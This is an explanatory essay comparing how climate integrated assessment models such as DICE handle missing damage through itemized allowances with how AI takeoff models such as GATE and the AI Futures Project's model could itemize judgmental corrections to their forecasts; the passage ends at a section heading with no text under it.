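# How climate integrated assessment models handle missing processes, and what AI takeoff models can borrow

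## What the two kinds of model calculate and what they leave out

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that joins modules from several fields, such as economics and climate science, and feeds the results of each into the others. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) dates the approach to work that the economist William Nordhaus published in 1979. It describes a climate IAM as three linked blocks: an economy that emits greenhouse gases, a climate that warms, and a damage function, an equation that turns warming into lost output. Governments use the results to judge how much it is worth paying to avoid a given amount of warming.

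In the 2020s, AI forecasters began building similarly structured models of takeoff, meaning how fast AI capabilities rise once AI does much of AI research. Climate IAMs and takeoff models both project decades past any data that could check them, and their builders knowingly leave out processes that matter.

### One ton of carbon dioxide in DICE

The best-known climate IAM is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which Nordhaus first developed around 1990. Its most important use is to estimate the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The current version is small enough that *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) prints nearly all of its equations in a few pages, and a reader can trace the effects of a single ton of emissions through them.

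World output depends on capital, labor and technology. Each dollar of output produces some emissions, at a rate that initially falls by 1.5 percent a year, and policy can cut emissions by a chosen fraction, at a cost. The carbon-cycle equations divide an extra ton of emissions among four reservoirs that drain at different speeds, and the sum of the four is the carbon still in the air. The reservoirs drain more slowly as past emissions accumulate, because land and ocean absorb a smaller share when they already hold more carbon. In the detailed carbon-cycle models that Barrage and Nordhaus use as a benchmark, 30 percent of a pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon is still in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tons.

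Carbon dioxide in the air traps heat in proportion to the logarithm of its concentration, so each doubling traps the same additional amount of heat. Two temperature equations, one for the upper ocean and one for the deep ocean, which warms more slowly, spread the warming over time. Doubling the concentration eventually causes 3.0 °C of warming. The damage function, a quadratic in temperature, converts warming into a percentage of world output lost. One ton emitted in 2020 therefore reduces output by a minute amount in 2050, 2100 and every later period.

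The last step is to add up losses that fall in different years. DICE discounts them, so a loss counts for less the later it comes. The discount rate is 4.5 percent a year in the near term and declines over time. Under current policies, the total for a ton emitted in 2020 is $66 in 2019 dollars. This figure depends heavily on the discount rate. A constant rate of 5 percent gives $32, 2 percent gives $176 and 1 percent gives $485. The differences are this large because discounting compounds. At 5 percent, a dollar of damage a century away counts for less than one cent today, and at 2 percent it counts for about 14 cents.

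DICE can also calculate the emissions cuts that maximize discounted well-being. On the standard settings, warming reaches 2.6 °C by 2100 under this "cost-benefit optimal" policy, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies, and a 2 °C limit fails the cost-benefit test. That limit passes if the discount rate is 2 percent or if damages are about three times as large. Omissions from the damage function can therefore change which policy is optimal in the model, as well as the calculated price of a ton of emissions.

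### Cost-benefit and process-based models

DICE is a cost-benefit IAM, in which output causes warming and warming reduces output. The models behind the emission pathways of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, are mostly of another kind, which Guivarch, Kriegler and colleagues (2022) call process-based IAMs in *Annex III* of the panel's report on mitigation. These represent energy technologies, land use and the activities that cause emissions in some detail, and modelers typically give them a climate target and look for the cheapest way to reach it. With few exceptions, they leave out the effect of climate damage on the economy. "A big part of the picture is not being captured," Céline Guivarch told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018).

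The two kinds of model draw different criticisms because they answer different questions. Critics of cost-benefit models mostly target the damage function and the discount rate. The IPCC annex reports criticisms that process-based models rely on carbon dioxide removal technologies that may never be available at scale, failed to anticipate the rapid progress of renewable energy, and represent little of how societies and institutions change. Leaving out climate damage matters less in a search for the cheapest route to a fixed target, where the target stands in for the damage, than in a cost-benefit model, where the omission directly changes the result.

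### One dollar of AI investment in GATE

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *GATE* as an integrated assessment model of AI automation. Like DICE, it has modules that pass results around a loop. There are three of them, and we can follow a dollar through them much as we followed the ton.

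The AI development module converts dollars into effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when the team wrote, buys roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year. Large purchases cost more per unit because chip factories take years to build, and in GATE the cost of expansion rises more than quadratically with its speed. Wear and obsolescence remove about 30 percent of the hardware each year.

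The dollar can go to research instead. Better chip designs help only the chips that factories have yet to make, while better algorithms raise the value of every chip already running. The equation for algorithms, before GATE imposes a ceiling on their efficiency, is

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

where S is algorithmic efficiency, I is spending on software research, θ sets the general productivity of that research and λ sets how strongly progress responds to money. The sign of φ carries much of the disagreement about AI progress. If φ is positive, good ideas get harder to find as the stock of them grows. If it is negative, each advance makes the next one easier.

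The automation module converts effective compute into a share of the economy's tasks that AI can do:

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here C is the effective compute behind the most capable system, f₀ is the share of tasks that machines already do, C₀ is the level of compute at which that share starts to rise and T is the level at which AI can do every task. If T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in compute between C₀ and T automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. Copies of the trained systems run on the compute that isn't used for training, and the model counts these copies as "digital workers".

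In the macroeconomic module, human and digital workers produce output using capital and a fixed resource such as land. Tasks complement one another, so abundant automated work cannot make up for a shortage of work that only people can do. A single hypothetical planner splits output between consumption and investment, and investment in chips and research starts the cycle again.

Users can switch on two add-ons. The first adjusts for research spillovers. The planner counts all the benefits of research, whereas a real company captures only some of them, and Erdil and colleagues think this pushes the baseline forecast too high. The add-on therefore scales down the returns to research by a factor the user picks. The second add-on makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before it covers every task, so the planner generally invests more cautiously.

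The automation curve follows Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model, which also tied the share of tasks that AI can perform to effective compute. Davidson introduced the term "FLOP gap" for the distance between C₀ and T on a logarithmic scale. If the gap is narrow, AI goes quickly from mattering somewhat to performing every task.

GATE is a borderline case under the definition of takeoff given above. Its input to AI research is money, and none of its equations represents how much of that research AI performs. AI speeds up its own development by raising the output that pays for chips and research. This feedback is less direct than the one that most worries people who write about takeoff.

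### What is missing, and which way it pushes

The table lists the main gaps that Erdil and colleagues acknowledge in their model, along with each gap's effect on the forecast where they name one.

| Missing from GATE | What the model has instead | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Supply, quality and cost of training data | Compute as the only input to training | Automation may come too early |
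| Technical progress outside AI | A constant level of general productivity | Economic effects may be too small |
| The difference between making AI cheaper and making it able to do new things | One index, effective compute | Key points may come too early or too late |
| Competing firms, prices and wages | One planner who maximizes welfare | Pace and pattern may be wrong in either direction |
| New kinds of work, and the difference between manual and mental tasks | A fixed set of tasks ranked by difficulty | No direction given; some economists expect new work to prevent full automation |
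| Retraining and job search | Workers who switch tasks at once, or never | Disruption too small or too large |
| Regulation that reserves jobs for people | No term | Growth may be too fast |
| Electricity supply and limits on chip manufacturing | A general cost of rapid expansion and a cap set by waste heat | Timing and extent of AI use could change substantially |

Leaving out data and regulation biases the forecast in the opposite direction from leaving out technical progress. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, so a reader can't tell which way to adjust the forecast.

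Testing more parameter values will not settle this. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) uses DICE to distinguish parametric from structural uncertainty. Parametric uncertainty concerns the numbers in equations that the modeler takes as given, such as the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which has a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Structural uncertainty concerns which equations belong in the model, and Cai's example is that DICE-2023 and DICE-2016 have different climate equations. In GATE, the compute needed for full automation is a parametric uncertainty, and the omission of data from the equations is a structural one. A modeler can run GATE a thousand times with different parameters and plot the spread, but every run lacks the same terms, so the spread shows only the uncertainty that the equations can express, even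 though it looks like all of it.

### Costs, curves and thresholds

Structural omissions distort a model's results differently depending on whether the model leaves out a cost or delay, uses the wrong functional form, or leaves out a threshold.

The simplest omission is a missing cost or delay. Barrage and Nordhaus note that the studies behind their damage estimate generally leave out effects such as ocean acidification, extreme events and the loss of species. For AI, the obvious example is training data. If developers run short of useful text, or need slow physical experiments to teach a system a practical skill, progress will be delayed however much compute they own. Modelers usually know the sign of the error from this kind of omission, so even a rough allowance can move the result in the right direction.

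A model can have sensible numbers in it and still mislead if its equations have the wrong shape, or functional form. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues recount how Simon Dietz and co-authors compared the climate modules in economic models with those of climate scientists, and found that most of the economists' modules put far too long a delay between an emission and the warming it causes. Because discounting gives less weight to later harm, a module with this delay could get the eventual warming right and still make the recommended carbon price too low. DICE-2023 has a new carbon cycle partly for this reason, but Barrage and Nordhaus report that it follows the detailed models poorly for very large pulses of carbon.

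Effective compute has a similar weakness. GATE multiplies hardware by a single figure for algorithmic efficiency, so a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Erdil and colleagues point out that an innovation might halve the compute needed for a small network but cut it to a tenth for a huge one. They also cite work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Extrapolating from today's runs would not reveal this limit until runs were close to it.

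DICE also leaves out thresholds. Its damage curve bends upward smoothly, and Barrage and Nordhaus say the curve does not reflect concerns about threshold damages and is not well suited to warming above 4 °C. Cai describes a version of the model with a tipping point added. The chance of tipping is zero below a certain temperature and grows with warming above it in each period, and tipping is irreversible. When Cai, Lenton and Lontzek put five interacting tipping risks into such a model, the initial social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold. Nordhaus looked at the Greenland ice sheet alone and found that it contributed little. The size of the correction evidently depends on which thresholds a modeler includes and whether one can set off another.

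GATE's clearest omission of a threshold comes from holding general productivity constant. Erdil and colleagues explain that if AI could raise productivity throughout the economy, growth would become hyperbolic for many parameter values, with the growth rate rising without limit. They left this effect out partly because unbounded consumption is hard to handle in a model whose planner maximizes consumption. The choice is reasonable for a first release, but it means the model cannot show whether the economy would cross from fast growth into runaway growth by that route, which is one of the main things a reader might want to know.

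A percentage allowance works badly for a threshold, because the unadjusted result may be nearly right on one side of the threshold and useless on the other. Whether a missing process is a delay or a threshold can also depend on circumstances. A shortage of data, for example, is only a delay if developers can overcome it by spending more, but otherwise it is a threshold.

Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that the shortcomings of climate IAMs made them close to useless for policy analysis. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that a decade of improvements in data, climate modules and computing has addressed much of the criticism, and Barrage and Nordhaus add that no model is meant to be an exact replica of the world. Neither reply settles how an official should use the $66 figure. Regulators need some figure, and everyone involved can name things missing from this one. A forecaster using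 GATE has the same problem. When a model omits something known to matter, its users have to decide whether to accept its output as it stands, correct it by judgment, rebuild the model, compare the output with other models' results, or stop treating it as a forecast.

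## How DICE allows for climate damage it cannot estimate

In DICE, all the harm from warming enters through one equation. Barrage and Nordhaus write it as

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

where T is the rise in global average surface temperature since 1765, Ω is the fraction of that year's world output lost to climate change, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ are constants. They set ψ₁ to zero, which leaves a single number, ψ₂ = 0.003467, to fix the whole curve. Multiplying it by the square of the warming gives a loss of 1.4 percent of output at 2 °C, 3.1 percent at 3 °C and 7.0 percent at 4.5 °C.

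Besides assuming that damage grows with the square of warming, Barrage and Nordhaus make two other assumptions. The first is that damage in a given year depends on that year's temperature, not on how fast the world warmed or how long it has stayed warm, although prolonged warming keeps raising sea levels. The second is that damage is proportional to output, so a world five times as rich loses five times as much at the same temperature.

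Just over half of the 3.1 percent comes from published studies of climate damage. The rest is an allowance for what those studies leave out.

### Objections to the curve

Economic theory gives no reason for damage to rise with the square of warming. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called the damage functions in DICE and similar models arbitrary, "made up to describe how GDP goes down when T goes up". The choice of power matters a great deal at high temperatures. If damage is set at 3.1 percent for 3 °C of warming, then at 6 °C it reaches 12.5 percent with a square, 25 percent with a cube and 50 percent with a fourth power. At 2 °C all three curves lie between 0.6 and 1.4 percent, so it would be hard to tell which is right even with good measurements of a slightly warmer world.

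Pindyck also objected to how modelers choose the coefficients. They generally pick values that produce almost no loss at 1 °C, one or two percent at 2 °C and two to four percent at 3 or 4 °C, in line with common opinion. In 2008 Nordhaus supported his figures with an IPCC range of 1 to 5 percent for 4 °C of warming, but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of integrated assessment models. Pindyck thought choosing coefficients this way might do little harm at 2 or 3 °C, where there was a rough consensus that damage would be small, but he considered it meaningless to use the same equation for 5 or 7 °C.

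Pindyck also objected that warming in DICE reduces each year's output but not the underlying growth of productivity. He expected warming to slow growth itself, because some losses are permanent and because money spent on coping with heat is not available for research and new capital. Small effects on growth compound, so lowering the annual growth rate by a quarter of a percentage point leaves output about 18 percent lower after 80 years.

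*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the studies behind the coefficient. Many of them add up losses sector by sector, a method Nordhaus introduced in 1991. He put about 87 percent of United States output in sectors that climate change would hardly affect, including manufacturing, finance and government, largely because the work happens indoors. Keen and colleagues object that fires and floods reach factories too, and that factories need workers, power and materials.

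Other studies estimate the effect of warming by comparing warm places with cold ones today. Alaska and Maryland are about equally rich, but this doesn't show that ten degrees of warming would do little harm, because places trade with one another. Florida can import grain from Iowa, but a planet that has warmed everywhere can't import food from somewhere unaffected. When Keen and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to American states, temperature explained only about 10 percent of the differences in income. Comparing states also can't reveal the effects of conditions that no state has yet experienced.

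Their sharpest criticism is that Nordhaus misread a 2008 survey of climate tipping points, thresholds past which a large part of the Earth system shifts to a different state. The survey, led by Timothy Lenton, put the threshold for Arctic summer sea ice at 0.5 to 2 °C of warming and the one for the Greenland ice sheet at 1 to 2 °C. Nordhaus had defended his smooth curve by saying that the survey found no critical tipping point with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached at least 3 °C. The 300 years were the time Greenland's ice would take to melt after passing its threshold, which it could reach much sooner. Lenton is a co-author of the critique, and the passages it quotes from the survey support its reading.

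Some critics would object to DICE even if it had a better damage curve. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, point out that the world was last 3 °C warmer than in preindustrial times about three million years ago, when seas were 10 to 20 meters higher. Nobody can list all the consequences of returning to such a climate, let alone assign them probabilities. DICE weighs costs against average damage, and in their view an average means little when the worst outcomes are unknown and enormous. They prefer a "guardrail" approach, in which governments first rule out paths with an unacceptable chance of catastrophe, then look for the cheapest remaining path.

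Part of their case rests on a result by the economist Martin Weitzman. If the probability of a disaster falls slowly enough as its size increases, the expected loss is infinite, and the model implies that people today should pay any price to avoid it. Nordhaus answered in 2009 that the problem disappears if the risk builds up slowly and the discount rate is high enough. Weitzman maintained that no plausible discount rate would remove it. Neither position depends on the coefficient in the damage equation, so better damage studies will not settle the disagreement.

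### Why keep a simple equation

In the working-paper version of their article, Barrage and Nordhaus attach what they call a warning label to the damage equation, which they calibrated for 1 to 4 °C. They argue that warming stays within that range for the first hundred years in the scenarios they run. This is a fairly good answer to Pindyck's point about 7 °C, but a weaker one to Keen and colleagues, who place several thresholds below 4 °C.

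They also argue that extra detail often does little to help answer the question at hand. For example, a small model makes it easier to see the trade-off between consumption now and the welfare of people a century from now. In their view, even an uncertain estimate of damage is indispensable for deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions.

Another advantage of printing a single coefficient is that critics can change it. Much of the evidence against DICE comes from economists who did so. Stern and colleagues cite Dietz and Stern, who put a stronger damage function into the model and got a carbon price of $32 to $103 a ton for 2015. They also cite Moore and Diaz, who let warming slow economic growth and found that the best policy then held warming below 2 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus ran a rival damage curve themselves, with damage of 9 percent at 3 °C, and report a social cost of carbon of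 $124 for 2020.

Stern and colleagues instead conclude from these experiments that a model whose recommendations change so much with its assumptions is a poor guide to policy. They are right that nobody should treat the $66 baseline as a measurement. But the alternatives also require judgment. Pindyck suggested that economists and climate scientists should agree on plausible sizes and probabilities for a catastrophe, much as Cold War analysts did for nuclear war, and work out what avoiding it would be worth. Those numbers would also be guesses. The two approaches differ in where the guesses enter and how easily an outsider can find them.

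### From 25 percent to an itemized allowance

Nordhaus has adjusted for missing damage from the beginning. In his 1991 paper, which Keen and colleagues quote, the effects he could quantify came to about a quarter of one percent of American national income for 3 °C of warming. He raised this to around 1 percent of world income to allow for the effects he couldn't quantify, so the allowance made up about three quarters of the estimate. He called the change "purely ad hoc", and his hunch was that the total was unlikely to exceed 2 percent.

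By the 2013 version of DICE, Nordhaus was using a fixed markup of 25 percent on the damage that studies had put a money value on, which made the allowance a fifth of the total. It had to cover lost species, ocean acidification, political reactions, sea-level rise, changes in ocean circulation, catastrophes, very long-term warming and uncertainty about nearly everything in the model. The markup had no breakdown showing how much was for catastrophes and how much for acidification, so a critic who disagreed about one of them had no specific number to correct.

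DICE-2023 builds its damage estimate from three separate components. A survey of published studies gives a loss of 1.62 percent of output at 3 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus add 1.0 percent for tipping points, taken from a study by Simon Dietz and co-authors that combined several of them in one model. They then add 0.5 percent by judgment to account for impacts that nobody has yet quantified reliably, uncertainty, and recent research that their survey does not reflect. The old 25 percent rule would have added 0.4 percent.

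The three parts sum to 3.12 percent damage at 3 °C. Damage rises with the square of warming, so the coefficient is 0.0312 divided by 3², or 0.003467. At 4.5 °C, warming is 1.5 times as great, so damage is 2.25 times as great, or 7.0 percent.

| Part of the estimate | 1.5 °C | 3 °C | 4.5 °C | 6 °C | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed studies | 0.4% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 52% |
| Tipping points | 0.25% | 1.0% | 2.25% | 4.0% | 32% |
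| Judgment | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 16% |
| Total | 0.8% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 12.5% | 100% |

The 6 °C column is outside the range that Barrage and Nordhaus vouch for. As the last column shows, 48 percent of the damage comes from outside the surveyed studies. For a fixed path of emissions and output, the social cost of carbon is proportional to the damage coefficient, so about $32 of the $66 comes from the two additions, including about $11 from judgment alone.

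The additions also reversed a decline in the damage coefficient. Keen and colleagues list the values Nordhaus used, which fell from 0.00284 in 2008 to 0.00227 in 2018. The surveyed studies alone would have lowered the coefficient to 0.0018 in 2023. With the additions, it is about 50% higher than in 2018.

### What an allowance of this kind gets wrong

Every part of the DICE damage estimate grows with the square of temperature, so each part makes up the same share of the total at 1.5 °C as at 6 °C. A markup for missing damage, whether 25 or 90 percent, raises the curve without changing its shape. These constant shares are hard to believe, because the surveyed studies draw mostly on experience of mild warming and probably miss a larger share of the damage as the world moves away from that experience.

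The tipping-point entry shows the difficulty best. It already reduces output by a quarter of a percent at 1.5 °C, and the equation has no temperature threshold for tipping.

Suppose that the surveyed studies were right up to 2.5 °C, and that crossing 2.5 °C cost an extra 5 percent of output. A modeler who knew only the correct total at 3 °C, 6.6 percent, could match it by multiplying the surveyed damage by about four. The scaled curve would then show a loss of 4.2 percent at 2.4 °C, where the true loss was 1.0 percent. Between 2.4 and 2.6 °C, it would show the loss rising by 0.7 percent of output, when the true increase was 5.2 percent. The social cost of carbon measures the harm from one more ton of emissions, so it depends on the slope of the curve. The scaled curve would therefore give a carbon price that was too high well below the threshold and far too low just before it.

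Barrage and Nordhaus also observe that imposing the 2 °C limit on the model is equivalent to giving the damage curve a sharp kink at 2 °C. Under the limit, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $76, compared with $50 on the model's optimal path without it.

Adding an allowance can also count the same harm twice. In an earlier estimate for DICE, Nordhaus included the risk that the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat toward western Europe, might shut down. According to Keen and colleagues, he assumed a shutdown would cost 25 percent of world output, later 30 percent, and gave it a probability of 0.6 percent at 3 °C of warming. The expected loss is under 0.2 percent of output, but Nordhaus valued avoiding the risk at 1 percent after allowing for people's risk aversion. That was about half of all the damage in his estimate at 3 °C. Anyone who averages published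 totals that include this estimate, and then adds a separate entry for tipping points that also covers ocean circulation, counts the shutdown risk twice.

The judgmental 0.5 percent carries a similar risk over time. Part of it stands in for recent research that the survey had not included. When a later survey includes that research, that part should be removed from the allowance, but Barrage and Nordhaus don't say how large it is.

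### Damage estimates from weather and growth

An allowance for missing damage would matter less if the underlying estimates were better, and since about 2012 economists have tried to improve them using weather records. They compare each country's growth in unusually warm years with its growth in ordinary ones, then apply the relationship to projected warming. Because this method compares each country only with itself, lasting differences between places, such as those between Alaska and Maryland, no longer distort the estimates. But one hot year is a poor substitute for a lasting change in climate, and the estimated damage depends heavily on whether lost growth is later recovered.

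The results differ widely. Keen and colleagues cite a study led by Marshall Burke that projects a 23 percent loss of world income by 2100 and one led by Matthew Kahn that projects 7 percent. Both extend relationships from the past half century to much greater warming, so they too leave out tipping points. *When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent studies of this type imply a social cost of carbon above $1,000 a ton, although their data and methods resemble those of studies with far lower figures.

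The best known of these estimates has been retracted. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported in *Nature* that climate change would reduce average world income by 19 percent by 2049. Four researchers then published critiques of the data and methods. As Retraction Watch reported, Kotz and his co-authors broadly agreed with the criticism, and in August 2025 they posted a revised analysis. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (December 3, 2025) confirms the retraction and the plan to submit a new version for review. In the revised analysis, damage by mid-century still exceeds the cost of cutting emissions.

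By then, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had just updated its climate scenarios based on the paper, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. The retraction doesn't show whether DICE's 3.1 percent is right, but it does show the risk of replacing a modest figure based on judgment with a much larger statistical one that few people have had time to check.

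Emmerling and colleagues tested such estimates on the recent past. The International Monetary Fund publishes five-year growth forecasts for more than 180 countries and has not systematically used climate projections in them, so the forecasts can represent growth without further climate shocks. The team calculated the losses that each damage function implied for countries' actual weather between 2011 and 2019, then subtracted them from the forecasts. A good damage function should bring the forecasts closer to actual growth.

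The best damage functions reduced the average forecast error by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, at most about 6 percent of it. This is weaker support than it seems, because the IMF's forecasts are too optimistic on average, so any function that lowers them all slightly will tend to reduce the error. The results are more informative about the harshest functions, which implied that several countries' economies should have shrunk when they did not. That counts against using those functions as guides to the next few years, but Emmerling and colleagues note that it does not rule out severe losses later in the century.

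Pooling studies has not produced agreement either. *Few and not so far between* (Howard and Sterner, 2017) combined published damage estimates statistically and found a social cost of carbon three to four times that of DICE-2013, or four to five times with catastrophic impacts included. The 9 percent curve that Barrage and Nordhaus tried comes from this work. Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat used the same general technique that year and estimated much lower damage. *Between Two Worlds* (2022) recounts that Nordhaus used both curves in the published version of his Nobel lecture to show how uncertain the damage is.

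Climate scientists tend to think that the economists' figures are too low. In February 2026 the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, for which they consulted more than 60 climate scientists in 12 countries. These scientists expect damage to spread from one sector to another as warming increases, and they doubt that growth would continue at a slightly lower rate. They object to tying damage to global average temperature, because most disruption comes from local heat waves, floods and droughts. They also object to measuring damage by GDP, which can rise after a disaster because rebuilding counts as output. The report advises modelers to stop presenting single best estimates and to state the level of warming at which their models may break down.

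This disagreement already existed in the early 1990s, when Nordhaus surveyed 19 experts. The three natural scientists who gave figures expected losses about 30 times as large as those expected by economists from outside environmental economics. Climate scientists know more about what a hotter world will be like, but they have no special knowledge of how economies adapt. Their judgment is therefore most relevant to the assumptions that damage is smooth and depends on the global average temperature. A flat allowance does not change those assumptions.

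### An itemized allowance for takeoff

AI forecasters already adjust their models' results by judgment, and they could set out those adjustments as in DICE-2023. They would need a reference quantity corresponding to DICE's damage at 3 °C. One candidate in GATE is the number of years effective compute takes to grow from C₀, where AI starts to take on more tasks, to T, where it can do all of them.

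| Entry | Basis | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Model result | The equations as published | 4.0 |
| Shortage of training data | A separate study of data supply | +1.0 |
| Electricity and chip factories | Construction times, counting only delay beyond the data shortage | +0.5 |
| Productivity growth outside AI, which pays for more chips | A version of the model with this effect added | −0.5 |
| Everything else | The forecaster's judgment | +0.5 |
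| Adjusted result | | 5.5 |

In DICE, all the additions raise the damage. In a takeoff model, some raise the estimate and others lower it, so the net adjustment can be small even when the separate ones are large. In the example, the net change is 1.5 years, but the separate changes add up to 2.5 years if their direction is ignored, and the larger figure better indicates how much the model leaves out.

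It would be easy to count the same delay twice. If developers can collect data while they wait for a power plant, the two delays overlap and only the longer one matters, so the electricity entry covers only the extra wait. A model fitted to past progress already accounts for the usual shortages of chips and data, so in that case only shortages worse than usual belong in the table.

A percentage markup would suit takeoff even less than it suits climate damage. If new power plants take two years to build, a 25 percent markup happens to add the right delay to a modeled takeoff of eight years, but it adds only three months to a takeoff of one year. A fixed delay is proportionally larger when the modeled takeoff is faster, so the forecaster should state the delay in years.

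Some possibilities, such as a software intelligence explosion, do not belong in the table. In such an explosion, better software alone keeps accelerating AI progress on a fixed stock of hardware. If φ in GATE's research equation is positive, so that ideas get harder to find, subtracting a year from the result does not make it a forecast of accelerating progress. The forecaster would have to rerun the model with equations that allow the acceleration, give that run its own probability, and report its dates separately from the 5.5 years.

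## How the AI Futures Project corrects its own model

The AI Futures Project publishes the results of its takeoff model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), and then publishes the different dates that the model's builders believe. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI quickly takes over AI research. Two of its forecasters, Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, each run the model with their own settings and then adjust the output by judgment, much as Barrage and Nordhaus add to their damage estimate. They have done this for several rounds of forecasts, so there is a short record of how the adjustments have fared.

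### Coding, research taste and what follows

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The model estimates when this AI will arrive using tests by METR, an organization that gives AI systems software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a chosen success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when an AI will have a long enough horizon to replace the programmers.

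The model then lets the trend speed up or slow down. Growth in compute and staff may slow, which would delay the coder, while AI help with research brings it forward. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last, even without that help. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

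Besides coding, research requires what the group calls "research taste", which is skill at choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to an AI whose taste matches that of the best human researcher, at which point human researchers are obsolete. Its length depends on how good the coder's taste already is, how fast taste improves, and how much it helps to code faster when experiments have to wait for computing power.

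In the third stage AI does all the research, and the model tracks how quickly it improves itself. Software progress follows the same kind of equation as in GATE, with β in place of φ for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute and coding stay fixed and only taste improves, then

growth rate of S ∝ taste · S^(−β), with taste ∝ S^m

where S is software efficiency and m is how strongly taste rises with it. The growth rate is therefore proportional to S^(m−β). If m exceeds β, progress accelerates without any new hardware, which is one form of software intelligence explosion. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. In the model's median case β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last and progress slows. If m were 27 percent higher, the two would be equal, and anything above that would produce acceleration.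 In 38 percent of the simulations, successive doublings do get faster.

The third stage continues until AI levels off near the limits of intelligence. The most advanced milestone in this stage is superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI that beats the best humans at nearly all mental work by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional. Compute also keeps growing, so some simulated takeoffs are fast even when taste alone would not make them fast.

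### Measurements and guesses

Only some of the model's inputs come from data, as its builders acknowledge. The table gives the source of the main ones.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and its doubling time | METR's tests, with judgment about which stretch of the trend to use |
| Compute and staff at the leading company | Estimates of past growth, projected forward |
| Time horizon needed to replace programmers | Guess |
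| How much sooner each doubling comes than the last | Guess, supported by the argument about infinite horizons |
| Speed at which AI research taste improves | Inferred from how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| Research taste of the first Automated Coder | Guess |

These guesses can shift the forecast by years. Replacing the accelerating horizon curve with a plain exponential, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, delayed the model's forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent systems, this brought the forecast forward to 2030. He says he is nervous about relying so heavily on the METR trend, though he considers it the best single source of evidence.

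Running the model thousands of times with different settings captures some of this doubt. The adjustments are mainly for processes that have no equation.

### A later coder and a faster takeoff

In December 2025 the model, with Lifland's settings, gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid 2032 for two main reasons. First, he thinks the model probably has undiscovered limitations and mistakes, which he expects to make it too optimistic on balance. Second, in the model, progress in training data is proportional to progress in algorithms. He suspects that data will be harder to get than this implies, especially where AI-generated data is a poor substitute.

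He also stretched the distribution. The model gave a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by 2062, and he put that point at 2085. This moved the late end of the forecast by 23 years, but the middle by only about a year and a half.

For takeoff, he adjusted the forecast in the opposite direction, raising the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year from 26 to 30 percent, and within three years from 43 to 60 percent. His reason was that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, any of which could supply more compute during a takeoff. It also leaves out the possibility that a company with abundant AI labor would switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Most of the increase is in the chance of a takeoff lasting one to three years, which rises from 17 to 30 percent. That fits his reasoning, because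 factories take longer to change than software.

The two corrections have opposite effects on the date of any milestone after the coder. Lifland's January 2026 median for AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work was the start of 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). That was 1.5 years earlier than the model's own date, even though his coder date was about 1.5 years later. His adjustments shortened the gap between the coder and expert-level medians from roughly five and a half years to two and a half. The modest change in the date for expert-level AI doesn't by itself show that he cut this gap by more than half.

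Kokotajlo adjusted the model's results less. His intuition was that events would resemble *AI 2027* but take a year or two longer, but the model gave later dates. He mostly deferred to it, keeping its median and widening the range in both directions, with a 9 percent chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance of still no general AI in 2050. For takeoff, he moved some probability from slow outcomes to fast ones and said he had drawn the new distribution by eye. He also mentioned private information, which outsiders cannot check, that pointed toward earlier dates.

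### How the first correction fared

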